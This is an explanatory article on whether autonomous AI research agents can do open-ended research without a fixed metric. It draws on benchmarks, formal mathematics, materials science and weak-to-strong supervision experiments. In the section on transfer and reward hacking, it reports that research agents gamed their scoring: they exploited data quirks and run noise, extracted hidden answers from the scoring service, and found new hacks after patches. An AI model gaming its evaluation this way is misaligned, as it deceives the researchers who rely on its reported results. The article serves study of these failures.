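# Benchmarkable and open-ended research problems: can autonomous research systems work without a fixed metric?

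## How autonomous research systems work and what a metric does in them

An autonomous research system, or research agent, is a language model run in a loop with software tools to plan, carry out and write up research with little or no human help. Many of these systems study machine learning, where experiments are usually programs and need no laboratory. Their clearest successes have come on problems with a metric. A metric is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns a research result into a number, such as how fast a program runs or how many test questions a model answers correctly. With a metric, an agent can try thousands of variations and keep the ones that score higher.

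Much research has no rule of that kind. Someone who wants to know why a phenomenon occurs can rarely write a formula in advance for scoring the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether agents can do good work on such questions, and the answer affects how much of science, and of AI development in particular, people can hand over to agents.

### The research loop

Deli Chen, in *From Copilots to Colleagues*, a survey that a research agent partly wrote, defines an autonomous research agent as software that receives a high-level objective and then goes through the cycle of hypothesis, experimental design, execution, analysis and refinement with minimal human intervention. Chen writes this as a function:

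A(G, E, K) → (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T, R)

Here G is the research goal in ordinary language, E is the available tools, and K is the knowledge the agent starts with. Each a is an action, each o is what the agent observes after it, and R is the final product, such as a paper or a piece of code. The agent chooses each action based on the earlier ones. The formula has no term for how good R is, so someone has to supply the metric if there is one.

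*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent investigating how the length of the warm-up affects a certain kind of reinforcement learning. The warm-up is the start of training, when a model's learning steps grow to full size. The agent searches the literature, forms a hypothesis (a longer warm-up might help only up to a point), writes training scripts with proper controls and runs them. It then reads the logs, computes statistics and repeats failed runs with different settings. It uses its findings to plan the next experiment, and after some number of rounds it writes a report.

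The model in such a system is the neural network that produces the text, including the plans and the code, but it cannot execute anything by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and working loop. Subagents are additional instances of a model that the main agent starts for a limited task, often with a clean memory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a scaffold named OpenClaw. Their agents had a Linux machine, a running research log, credit for graphics processors and a way to check their remaining money and time. One subagent saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, with instructions to judge the paper as a referee would.

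Other scaffolds divide the loop more finely. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how a simulated four-legged robot learns to find its way between obstacles. In its system, one subagent searches the literature, another proposes the experiment, and others build it, check the code, fix crashes and analyse the outcome. Before each run, the system records a prediction and the result that would refute it, and neither can be changed afterwards. Dividing the work this way can require many model calls. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), a spatial statistics project that ended in a four-page paper took 74 subagent sessions and 1,625 model calls.

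More structure does not always help. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with no prescribed workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the fixed sequence rushed through planning into a full training run. Agents that could order their own work ran a small test of the assumption first. Wen and colleagues made these observations during development and did not validate them at full scale.

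### Metrics, verifiers and proxies

The simplest version of the loop is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, its agent proposes a change to a training program, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves. This general approach is called hill-climbing.

A metric measures how good a result is. A verifier is a program or procedure, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that decides whether a result is correct. Many tasks use both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The checks are the verifier and the running time is the metric. Without the checks, an agent could get a very short running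 time by deleting the training code.

A proxy is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Anthropic (2026) points to public benchmarks for faults in language models, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). People want to know whether a model will deceive them in real use, and a test set only samples that. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the same work that evaluations like Petri, an automated audit of a model's behaviour, are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Whether a number is a proxy also depends on the purpose. The training time of a small model is a proxy if the aim is to learn how to train a large one, but it is the goal itself if the aim is to train the small model.

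A problem is benchmarkable if a fixed metric can score any attempt at it automatically. Wen and colleagues use the word "outcome-gradable". Their own subject is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from the flawed labels of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They score each attempt by the "performance gap recovered":

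PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test questions held back from training, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Weak-to-strong supervision is also an open problem, meaning that nobody has solved it yet. A problem is open-ended, by contrast, when no rule fixed in advance determines what counts as a good answer or which of two answers is better. The literature uses the term loosely. Anthropic presents the weak-to-strong project as open-ended research, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among automatically verifiable tasks. The agents devised their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule beforehand, so by the definitions above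 the problem is open and benchmarkable.

A project can also become open-ended partway through. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow Thomas Kuhn's idea of puzzle-solving, which is research within accepted goals, methods and criteria. They contrast it with the search for new research directions, during which the goals and the criteria for a valid result may themselves be unstable. A single workflow can move from routine execution into exploration, for example when a standard measurement gives an unexpected result.

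### The jobs of a metric

A metric has several uses in the loop, and two sample problems help to distinguish them. One is to reduce the time it takes to train a given model to the same loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. A real example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss. In the variant that Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes, agents try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights) and some related settings.

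The other problem is to find out why emergent misalignment happens. This is when further training on harmful or risky responses of one narrow kind makes a model behave badly in areas the new data didn't cover.

A research project begins with choosing a question. In the training-speed problem, a timer and a target loss are enough to define the project. Metrics also influence the choice of question more widely, because researchers like subjects on which they can show progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, say they chose failures that public benchmarks already covered because it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research. The question of why emergent misalignment occurs is less clearly defined. It might mean asking which training examples cause the effect, what changes inside the network, or why one model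 shows it and another does not, and there is no scale for comparing the worth of these questions.

Once an agent has a question, it has to rank candidate ideas. For training speed, it can give forty optimizer settings a short run each and sort them by result. For emergent misalignment, the candidates are explanations. The model may have picked up a generally malicious character from the data, or the new training may merely have worn away its earlier safety training. Experiments on either idea can measure quantities such as the share of harmful answers, but a higher share does not make an explanation better. Kirgis and colleagues argue generally that agents cannot arrive at a set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by hill-climbing. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that no one can derive the direction of research from the metric even when the experiments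 have one. Their scaffold uses a stored model of one researcher's preferences to make such choices.

A metric can also signal when to abandon an approach. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) compares every result with the best version so far, which makes the search greedy, meaning that it favours whatever raises the score now. This signal is useful but crude, as an example from Wen and colleagues shows. They describe a training run that fails because its gradients, the quantities that steer each update, grow out of control. A search procedure that had only the bad score might drop the whole line of work, while an agent that reads the training logs could correct a setting and run it again.

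A bad result is even harder to interpret in research on emergent misalignment. If the retrained model behaves normally, the hypothesis may be wrong, the data set may be too small, or the test for misbehaviour may not be sensitive enough. The system in *YouRA* (2026) marks every sub-hypothesis as validated, refuted or escalated, and after a failure it has the agent repair the code, retry the same hypothesis or design a new one. The labels give the decision a structure, but a model or person still has to make it.

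An autonomous research system also needs a way to decide when to stop. A speed contest can end when a run reaches a fixed target or breaks the record, though the score cannot show that no faster recipe exists. A search for an explanation has no comparable stopping point. In *PaperClaw* (2026), the agent proposes, tests and reflects until enough hypotheses have support to make a paper, so someone has to judge how much is enough. The project in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* used review gates and caps. Its search for ideas ended at the third round of criticism, the last one allowed. The resulting hypothesis failed its review gate twice, and the managing agent went back to the literature and added fifteen citations before it tried again and passed. A cap limits the cost, but an agent that reaches one may be no nearer to an answer.

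Finally, a metric lets other people verify the result. Anyone who doubts a training-speed record can run the code, time it and check the loss, without trusting the agent or understanding why the change works. Readers of a proposed explanation of emergent misalignment instead have to judge whether the experiments rule out rival explanations and whether the effect would appear in other models, and competent readers may disagree.

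A study of emergent misalignment may therefore measure something in every experiment and still have no metric for choosing its question or deciding when that question has been answered. The later sections discuss possible substitutes for a metric in each of these decisions: conditions that scientists write, review by people or AI systems, and measures that agents build for themselves.

### Plans for automation and the evidence behind them

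The question became pressing in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies set out to automate their own research. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the goal has been met. The company aims next for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) reports could set its own research questions. Choosing questions is the part of research where a metric is least likely to be available. For now, people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write.

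Anthropic describes much the same division of labour. Its agents are good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set, while people keep an advantage in three parts of the loop: choosing problems (selection), knowing which results to trust (certification) and recognising dead ends (abandonment).

Most of the evidence that agents can do research comes from scored tasks. Kirgis and colleagues survey 31 evaluations and demonstrations of AI research by agents, and 27 of them use automatically verifiable tasks.

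| What grades the work | Entries | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark's fixed tests | 12 | Reproduce or extend published studies, or improve models on set tasks |
| A score inside an improvement loop | 10 | Change a model, a training recipe or an agent's own code, and keep what scores higher |
| A language model, usually with a rubric or a reference paper | 5 | Reimplement papers, answer research questions or write whole manuscripts |
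| Blind peer review | 2 | Write papers for submission to a conference or workshop |
| Other human review | 2 | Produce findings or reports that researchers then assess |

RE-Bench is a typical benchmark, with seven time-limited research-engineering problems and a program that scores the outcome. Karpathy's *autoresearch* and the nanoGPT speedrun belong with the improvement loops. The entries that a language model grades are harder to classify as automatic. In PaperBench, for instance, a model grades attempts to reimplement twenty published papers against a rubric, a list of separate conditions. The conditions are fixed and no person has to grade the runs, but applying them takes judgement, unlike timing a program. MLR-Bench, which has "open-ended" in its title, uses a model to score entire manuscripts.

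Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, says that convincing evaluations of autonomous research are still lacking and notes that Anthropic's internal test of automated AI research is an optimisation task. Prime Intellect itself contributed 153 more runs of the nanoGPT speedrun, which is also a scored task. Wen and colleagues would extend this approach to alignment research, where they expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results and rejected them.

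## Which research problems resist a fixed metric

Research problems differ in what feedback a researcher can get, how soon it comes and how reliable it is. The table sorts them into six groups by these differences. A large project usually contains problems from several groups, and a problem can change groups when someone invents a better test.

| Feedback | Example | When it comes | Reliability | Job of the metric that is missing |
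|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every attempt | Making a biology model run faster | After each run | Exact for speed | Choosing the question |
| A verifier but no partial credit | Refuting a conjecture | Once a whole proof exists | Near certain, if the formal statement is the intended one | Ranking ideas, knowing when to abandon one |
| Slow, costly or ambiguous measurements | Making a new battery material | After hours or months | Each result needs interpretation | Cheap ranking, knowing when to abandon an idea |
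| Several competing aims | Choosing between battery materials | As the test of each property ends | Good for single properties only | Deciding which of two results is better |
| No experiment yet | Whether light needs a medium to travel through | After someone devises the experiment | Depends on the design | Ranking explanations, knowing when to stop |
| No agreed test | Defining cooperation | At no definite point | Experts disagree | All of them, including verification by others |

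Work on making software faster has the most complete feedback. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a project in which Claude sped up more than 30 open-source models that predict or design biological molecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times faster on average. Every version of these programs could be scored by timing it, but the project itself was not chosen that way. Anthropic chose it because an earlier protein-design effort had allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, which most protein designers could not afford.

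### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians have no fixed metric for progress on a half-finished proof. They can get feedback from proof checkers such as Lean. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that when a proof fails, the checker returns a detailed error trace within seconds. The trace locates the broken step but doesn't show whether the approach can ever work. A proof with one gap left may be an hour from completion or hopeless. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel (2026) similarly writes that nobody knows how hard a mathematical idea is to find until someone has found it.

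AI systems solved several famous open problems of this kind in the autumn of 2026. One concerned 3-SAT, in which a logical formula is given as a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. With n variables, there are 2^n possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Under ETH, a clever algorithm may reduce the exponent by some factor, but its running time still grows exponentially.

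OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis in October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of its algorithm, for a formula with n variables and m clauses of any fixed length, as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

For every positive c, the second exponent falls below cn once n is large enough, so the constant that ETH requires cannot exist. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic had its own refutation, also formalised in Lean. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word).

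Running time, the natural metric for a search like this, would have been useless. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that attains the paper's main bound, that size is 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that anyone could run, and an agent that kept only its faster programs would have had no reason to keep it.

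Two later proofs fit the same pattern. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, the same month he wrote it. The permanent, like the more familiar determinant, is a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The theorem establishes that no formula-like procedure can compute the permanent with only polynomially many additions and multiplications, although one can compute the determinant that way. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs have Lean versions.

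*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a solution that Anthropic posted on December 2. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Partial credit makes little sense here, because an operator with even one such subspace is not a counterexample.

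A very hard problem with no score to improve can therefore still suit an autonomous agent. Models may well have learned to prove theorems from scored exercises, but these conjectures offered no score, so the agent has to judge for itself which ideas are promising and when to drop one. The checker is used at the end, to establish that the agent has finished and to let other people rely on the result. Lean served this purpose in September too, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formalised its results in full.

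Even a formally checked proof requires some human judgement. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), is less concerned about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, since a flawless check may then apply to a different theorem from the intended one. For ETH, Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result. Lean also doesn't check readability, so it would accept an unreadable proof as well as a simple one. Impagliazzo called the first write-up OpenAI sent out completely unreadable, as 许 (2026) reported for China Science Daily in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and the mathematicians OpenAI had brought in rewrote it before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound.

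Deciding which conjectures are worth having is a different problem from proving them, as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) illustrates. In 1999 no checker could have assessed the proposal, because nobody could prove or refute it. Researchers took it up for its consequences. If ETH held, for example, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points would take time exponential in n. Fortnow defended such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded some might be false, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, so a problem that was hard under the assumption was probably hard in practice.

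ETH helped researchers organise the study of hard problems for 27 years, even though it turned out to be false. Lean, meanwhile, would accept any number of true theorems that interest nobody. So although a checker can certify truth, truth is a poor guide to whether a conjecture was worth proposing. Complexity theorists now have to decide, without a verifier, which assumption, if any, should replace ETH.

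### Slow tests and competing aims

Bisht and colleagues accept that agents can work autonomously in mathematics but have doubts about the natural sciences. Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions between the electrodes of a solid-state battery. A good electrolyte must conduct ions well and remain chemically stable.

The first difficulty is time. A density functional theory calculation, which approximates the behaviour of a material's electrons, takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material in a laboratory can take months. An agent on the nanoGPT speedrun can try an optimizer setting just to see what happens, but a chemist limited to a few syntheses a year has to rank candidate materials mostly by the proxy.

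Researchers must then interpret the measurement. To find how well a sample conducts, they record its impedance spectrum, a curve of its electrical response at different frequencies. The bulk of the material, the boundaries between its grains and the contacts with the electrodes all contribute to the curve, and separating them takes expertise that researchers seldom write down. A disappointing value may mean that the material is poor, that the sample was badly made or that the simulation used to choose it was wrong, so the value alone is not enough to decide whether to abandon the idea. Bisht and colleagues warn that a system with a fixed reward, such as agreement between simulation and experiment, might discard the candidate that could have exposed a fault in the simulation.

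Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals is an extreme case. In 1982 he observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, until they recognised a new class of ordered but non-periodic solids. The measurement had been available from the start, but scientists had not agreed that it was evidence of anything.

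Faster instruments would not settle how to weigh competing aims. One electrolyte might conduct twice as well as another but react with the electrode or be impossible to manufacture in volume. Conductivity, stability at the interface, ease of manufacture, recyclability and environmental impact all matter, and chemistry does not determine how much each should count. A team can assign weights and add up the scores. Bisht and colleagues describe the emphasis on conductivity over the other aims as a human choice that the system inherits, and they add that the right weights change during a project as researchers learn which obstacle is the most serious. A program can find the best material for a given set of weights, but if the weights are in doubt, it cannot determine which of two materials is better.

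Theories also have competing virtues. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Marcin Abram (2026) considers it hard, perhaps impossible, to give a theoretical explanation in physics a single score. A reader has to weigh its mathematical correctness, physical plausibility, clarity, novelty and specificity, and how honestly it states its limits. A program could check some of these, but a formally flawless derivation can still start from the wrong physical model.

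### Questions without a test

In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this belief had little evidence behind it, and that physicists gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An agent asked in 1870 whether the aether existed could have listed rival hypotheses, but it would have had no result to rank them by. It would first have had to devise an experiment whose outcome depended on the answer, which was most of the problem.

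*The Immortal Killifish Problem* gives a present-day example, in which Moskowitz asked Claude Opus to "cure aging". After considering several kinds of treatment, Opus concluded that researchers needed a fast, reliable way to test treatments more than they needed new ones. It proposed an automated farm of killifish, which are small, short-lived vertebrates. The project would first produce a test, which researchers could then use to score treatments in the search for a cure.

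Researchers can sometimes write a test before anything can pass it. Moskowitz's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA that requires repeated heating. The heat destroyed the polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying. Researchers could therefore screen organisms from hot places for a polymerase that survives, scoring each enzyme by its activity after many heating cycles. But the enzyme that made PCR practical came from a bacterium that Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze had found in Yellowstone's hot springs in the 1960s, while investigating whether anything could live in such heat. No measure of usefulness available at the time would have favoured their discovery, which remained obscure for more than a decade.

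It is hard to imagine a test for some conceptual questions. The forum post *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* discusses what cooperation and collusion are. People could use a mathematical definition to train AI systems to cooperate, evaluate how well they do it and write rules against collusion. The post argues, with low confidence, that such concepts may have no precise definition, and that a definition that suits one setting may not suit another. If two researchers propose different definitions, an experiment will not decide between them, because they would first have to agree on which of the observed behaviours were cooperative. A metric would be of no use here, though the researchers can still argue about examples, and sometimes one persuades the other.

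### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI alignment researchers often describe these differences on a single scale, from crisp to fuzzy. Jan Leike introduced it in a November 2024 post on "crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. As Bowkis and colleagues define the terms, a crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

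The scale measures agreement about criteria, but a problem can resist a metric in other ways too. The task of refuting ETH was perfectly crisp but had no score to improve step by step. Whether a given electrolyte survives a thousand charging cycles is also a fairly crisp question, but it takes a long time to answer. Some fuzzy tasks, by contrast, are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

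Crisp tasks also tend to contain fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. An agent can count its successes, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. The count depends on these decisions but doesn't show whether they were sound. Benchmarks tend to leave such decisions out. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that benchmarks draw too heavily on tasks that suit hill-climbing, and so make models look more capable than they are. It suggests asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept an AI-written change, which usually requires more than passing the tests.

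### Can enough effort make any problem benchmarkable?

One objection is that these problems lack a metric only until someone works hard enough to find one. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, comes close to this view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He notes that researchers already measure weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered (PGR), and assess production models through automated auditing, in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaviour and a third judges the record. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise against it and refining it until it is so hard to cheat that the agents produce something interesting.

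Mathematics gives this view some support. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes trying to formalise a short, well-known proof about randomised computation. The clever part went into Lean without much trouble. The obstacle was a statement so obvious that he had left it out of his own account: that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, and Fortnow added that readers might ignore the whole post. The obstacle that had looked serious when he drafted it was mostly the amount of work involved.

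Protein structure prediction is the best-known success outside mathematics. The problem had been open for fifty years, and researchers shared the target of matching structures determined in laboratories, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold eventually met. According to Moskowitz, this target at least partly left out how proteins move, what they bind to, their surroundings in the cell and what they do. Biologists who wanted to know a protein's function got its shape instead, but this was still worthwhile because the shape has many uses and a program could test thousands of predictions of it.

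Replacing a purpose with a measurable objective can also go badly. DeepMind's GNoME system searched for new crystals using a computable measure of stability and predicted 2.2 million structures. Bisht and colleagues report that when Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its proposals for novelty, practical use and whether anyone could make them, the overwhelming majority failed on at least one count. Moskowitz argues that each step from a purpose to a measurable objective contains a hypothesis that progress on the objective will advance the purpose, and gives a trial of heart drugs as a case where the hypothesis was false. Doctors knew that patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats very well. But after ten months on average, 43 patients on the drugs had died of arrhythmia,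 against 16 on placebo.

The doctors found out because they could also count deaths. Replacing a goal with a metric is much safer when someone can occasionally check the metric against the goal. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this to AI research. Ideas for making models more capable are hard to score, but good ones eventually improve benchmark results. The corresponding check for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. Leike acknowledges that once models do things people no longer understand, the work would feel more like hill-climbing on a test that one can neither inspect nor fully trust. His team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite much effort.

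The objection therefore seems right about many individual problems but weaker as a claim about research as a whole, because translating open-ended problems into benchmarkable ones is usually open-ended work itself. Weak-to-strong supervision became benchmarkable only after researchers had invented the set-up and the PGR. They had no score to show that the set-up was a good stand-in for people supervising a more capable AI, and experts can still disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues place the invention of such set-ups and metrics after the stage of automation in which agents optimise metrics that people give them.

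## What research agents achieve when they are given a score to raise

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is an early research agent built around a score. It uses language models to write variations on a population of programs and keeps the variations that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the scoring function. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that critical parts of Google's infrastructure now use algorithms that the system optimised.

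Karpathy's *autoresearch* applied a simpler loop to the training of a small language model. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Some critics considered this little more than AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. Karpathy replied that his agent, unlike those methods, writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. He also thought a swarm of agents could work this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

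Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision is a harder test of that idea, because researchers had worked on the problem for more than two years without finding a method that worked well everywhere.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that human judges rate highly, which works only while the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. To study what happens when judges no longer can, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels.

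The larger model usually did better than the smaller model that supervised it. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their models.

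The PGR, the share of this gap that the student recovers, comes from the same paper. Suppose the weak teacher picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and the strong model would pick it 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's labels, then

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

With the same teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.97 would mean the student was right 79.4% of the time. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

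Wen and colleagues used chat preferences as their main task, with a teacher model of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Both models are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store, so that any agent could build on another's work. The sandboxes did not contain the correct labels. An agent could test an idea any number of times by sending its student's predictions to a scoring service on another machine, which returned a PGR.

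Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers had expected some of the methods to fail. One of these, "overlap density", uses the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. Examples that the model represents similarly should have the same label, so a label that differs from its neighbours' is suspect. The method combines this test with a few related ones and trains the student on the half of the data that passes best. It had a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe the idea as alien but understandable. They say that checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have.

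The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents had many more hours and were free to invent new ones. The agents could also score as many attempts as they wanted on the same test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The best of many attempts on one set of questions will usually score somewhat higher on them than on new ones, so the results on other data matter more.

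### Transfer and reward hacking

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct and judging whether programs are correct. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before any training, and those guesses were much poorer for code.

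Transfer to a production model was weaker still. Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also tested only one idea once, so the result is weak evidence that such methods cannot work at scale. But it fits their broader observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

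Even a PGR of 1 on every available data set would leave open whether a method that works on these models would also work for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably know human behaviour very well, which may make it easy for them to imitate their supervisors' mistakes. Today's models may have no comparable knowledge of a weaker model's mistakes and so may avoid them more easily.

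The agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some used accidental patterns in the data to find answers without learning from the teacher. Others exploited chance variation between runs, or extracted information about the hidden answers from the scoring service. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to hacking, but none of them predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

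Test questions from a different source were not a reliable safeguard either, because the accidental patterns in the mathematics and code data appeared there too. The researchers had chosen the chat data for the main search because it was harder to hack. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. It concludes that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with and people who inspect their methods.

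### Reducing measured alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents problems closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. The problems were ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. An agent wrote up its method, a monitoring model checked the code, and the training ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents never saw the test questions.

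The score resembles the PGR. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0. Scoring by the geometric mean therefore requires an agent to improve on every benchmark, which makes it harder to raise the score by exploiting a quirk in one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

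The agents' reported methods closed from 26% of the distance for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models scored as safer in almost every comparison on Petri, the automated audit.

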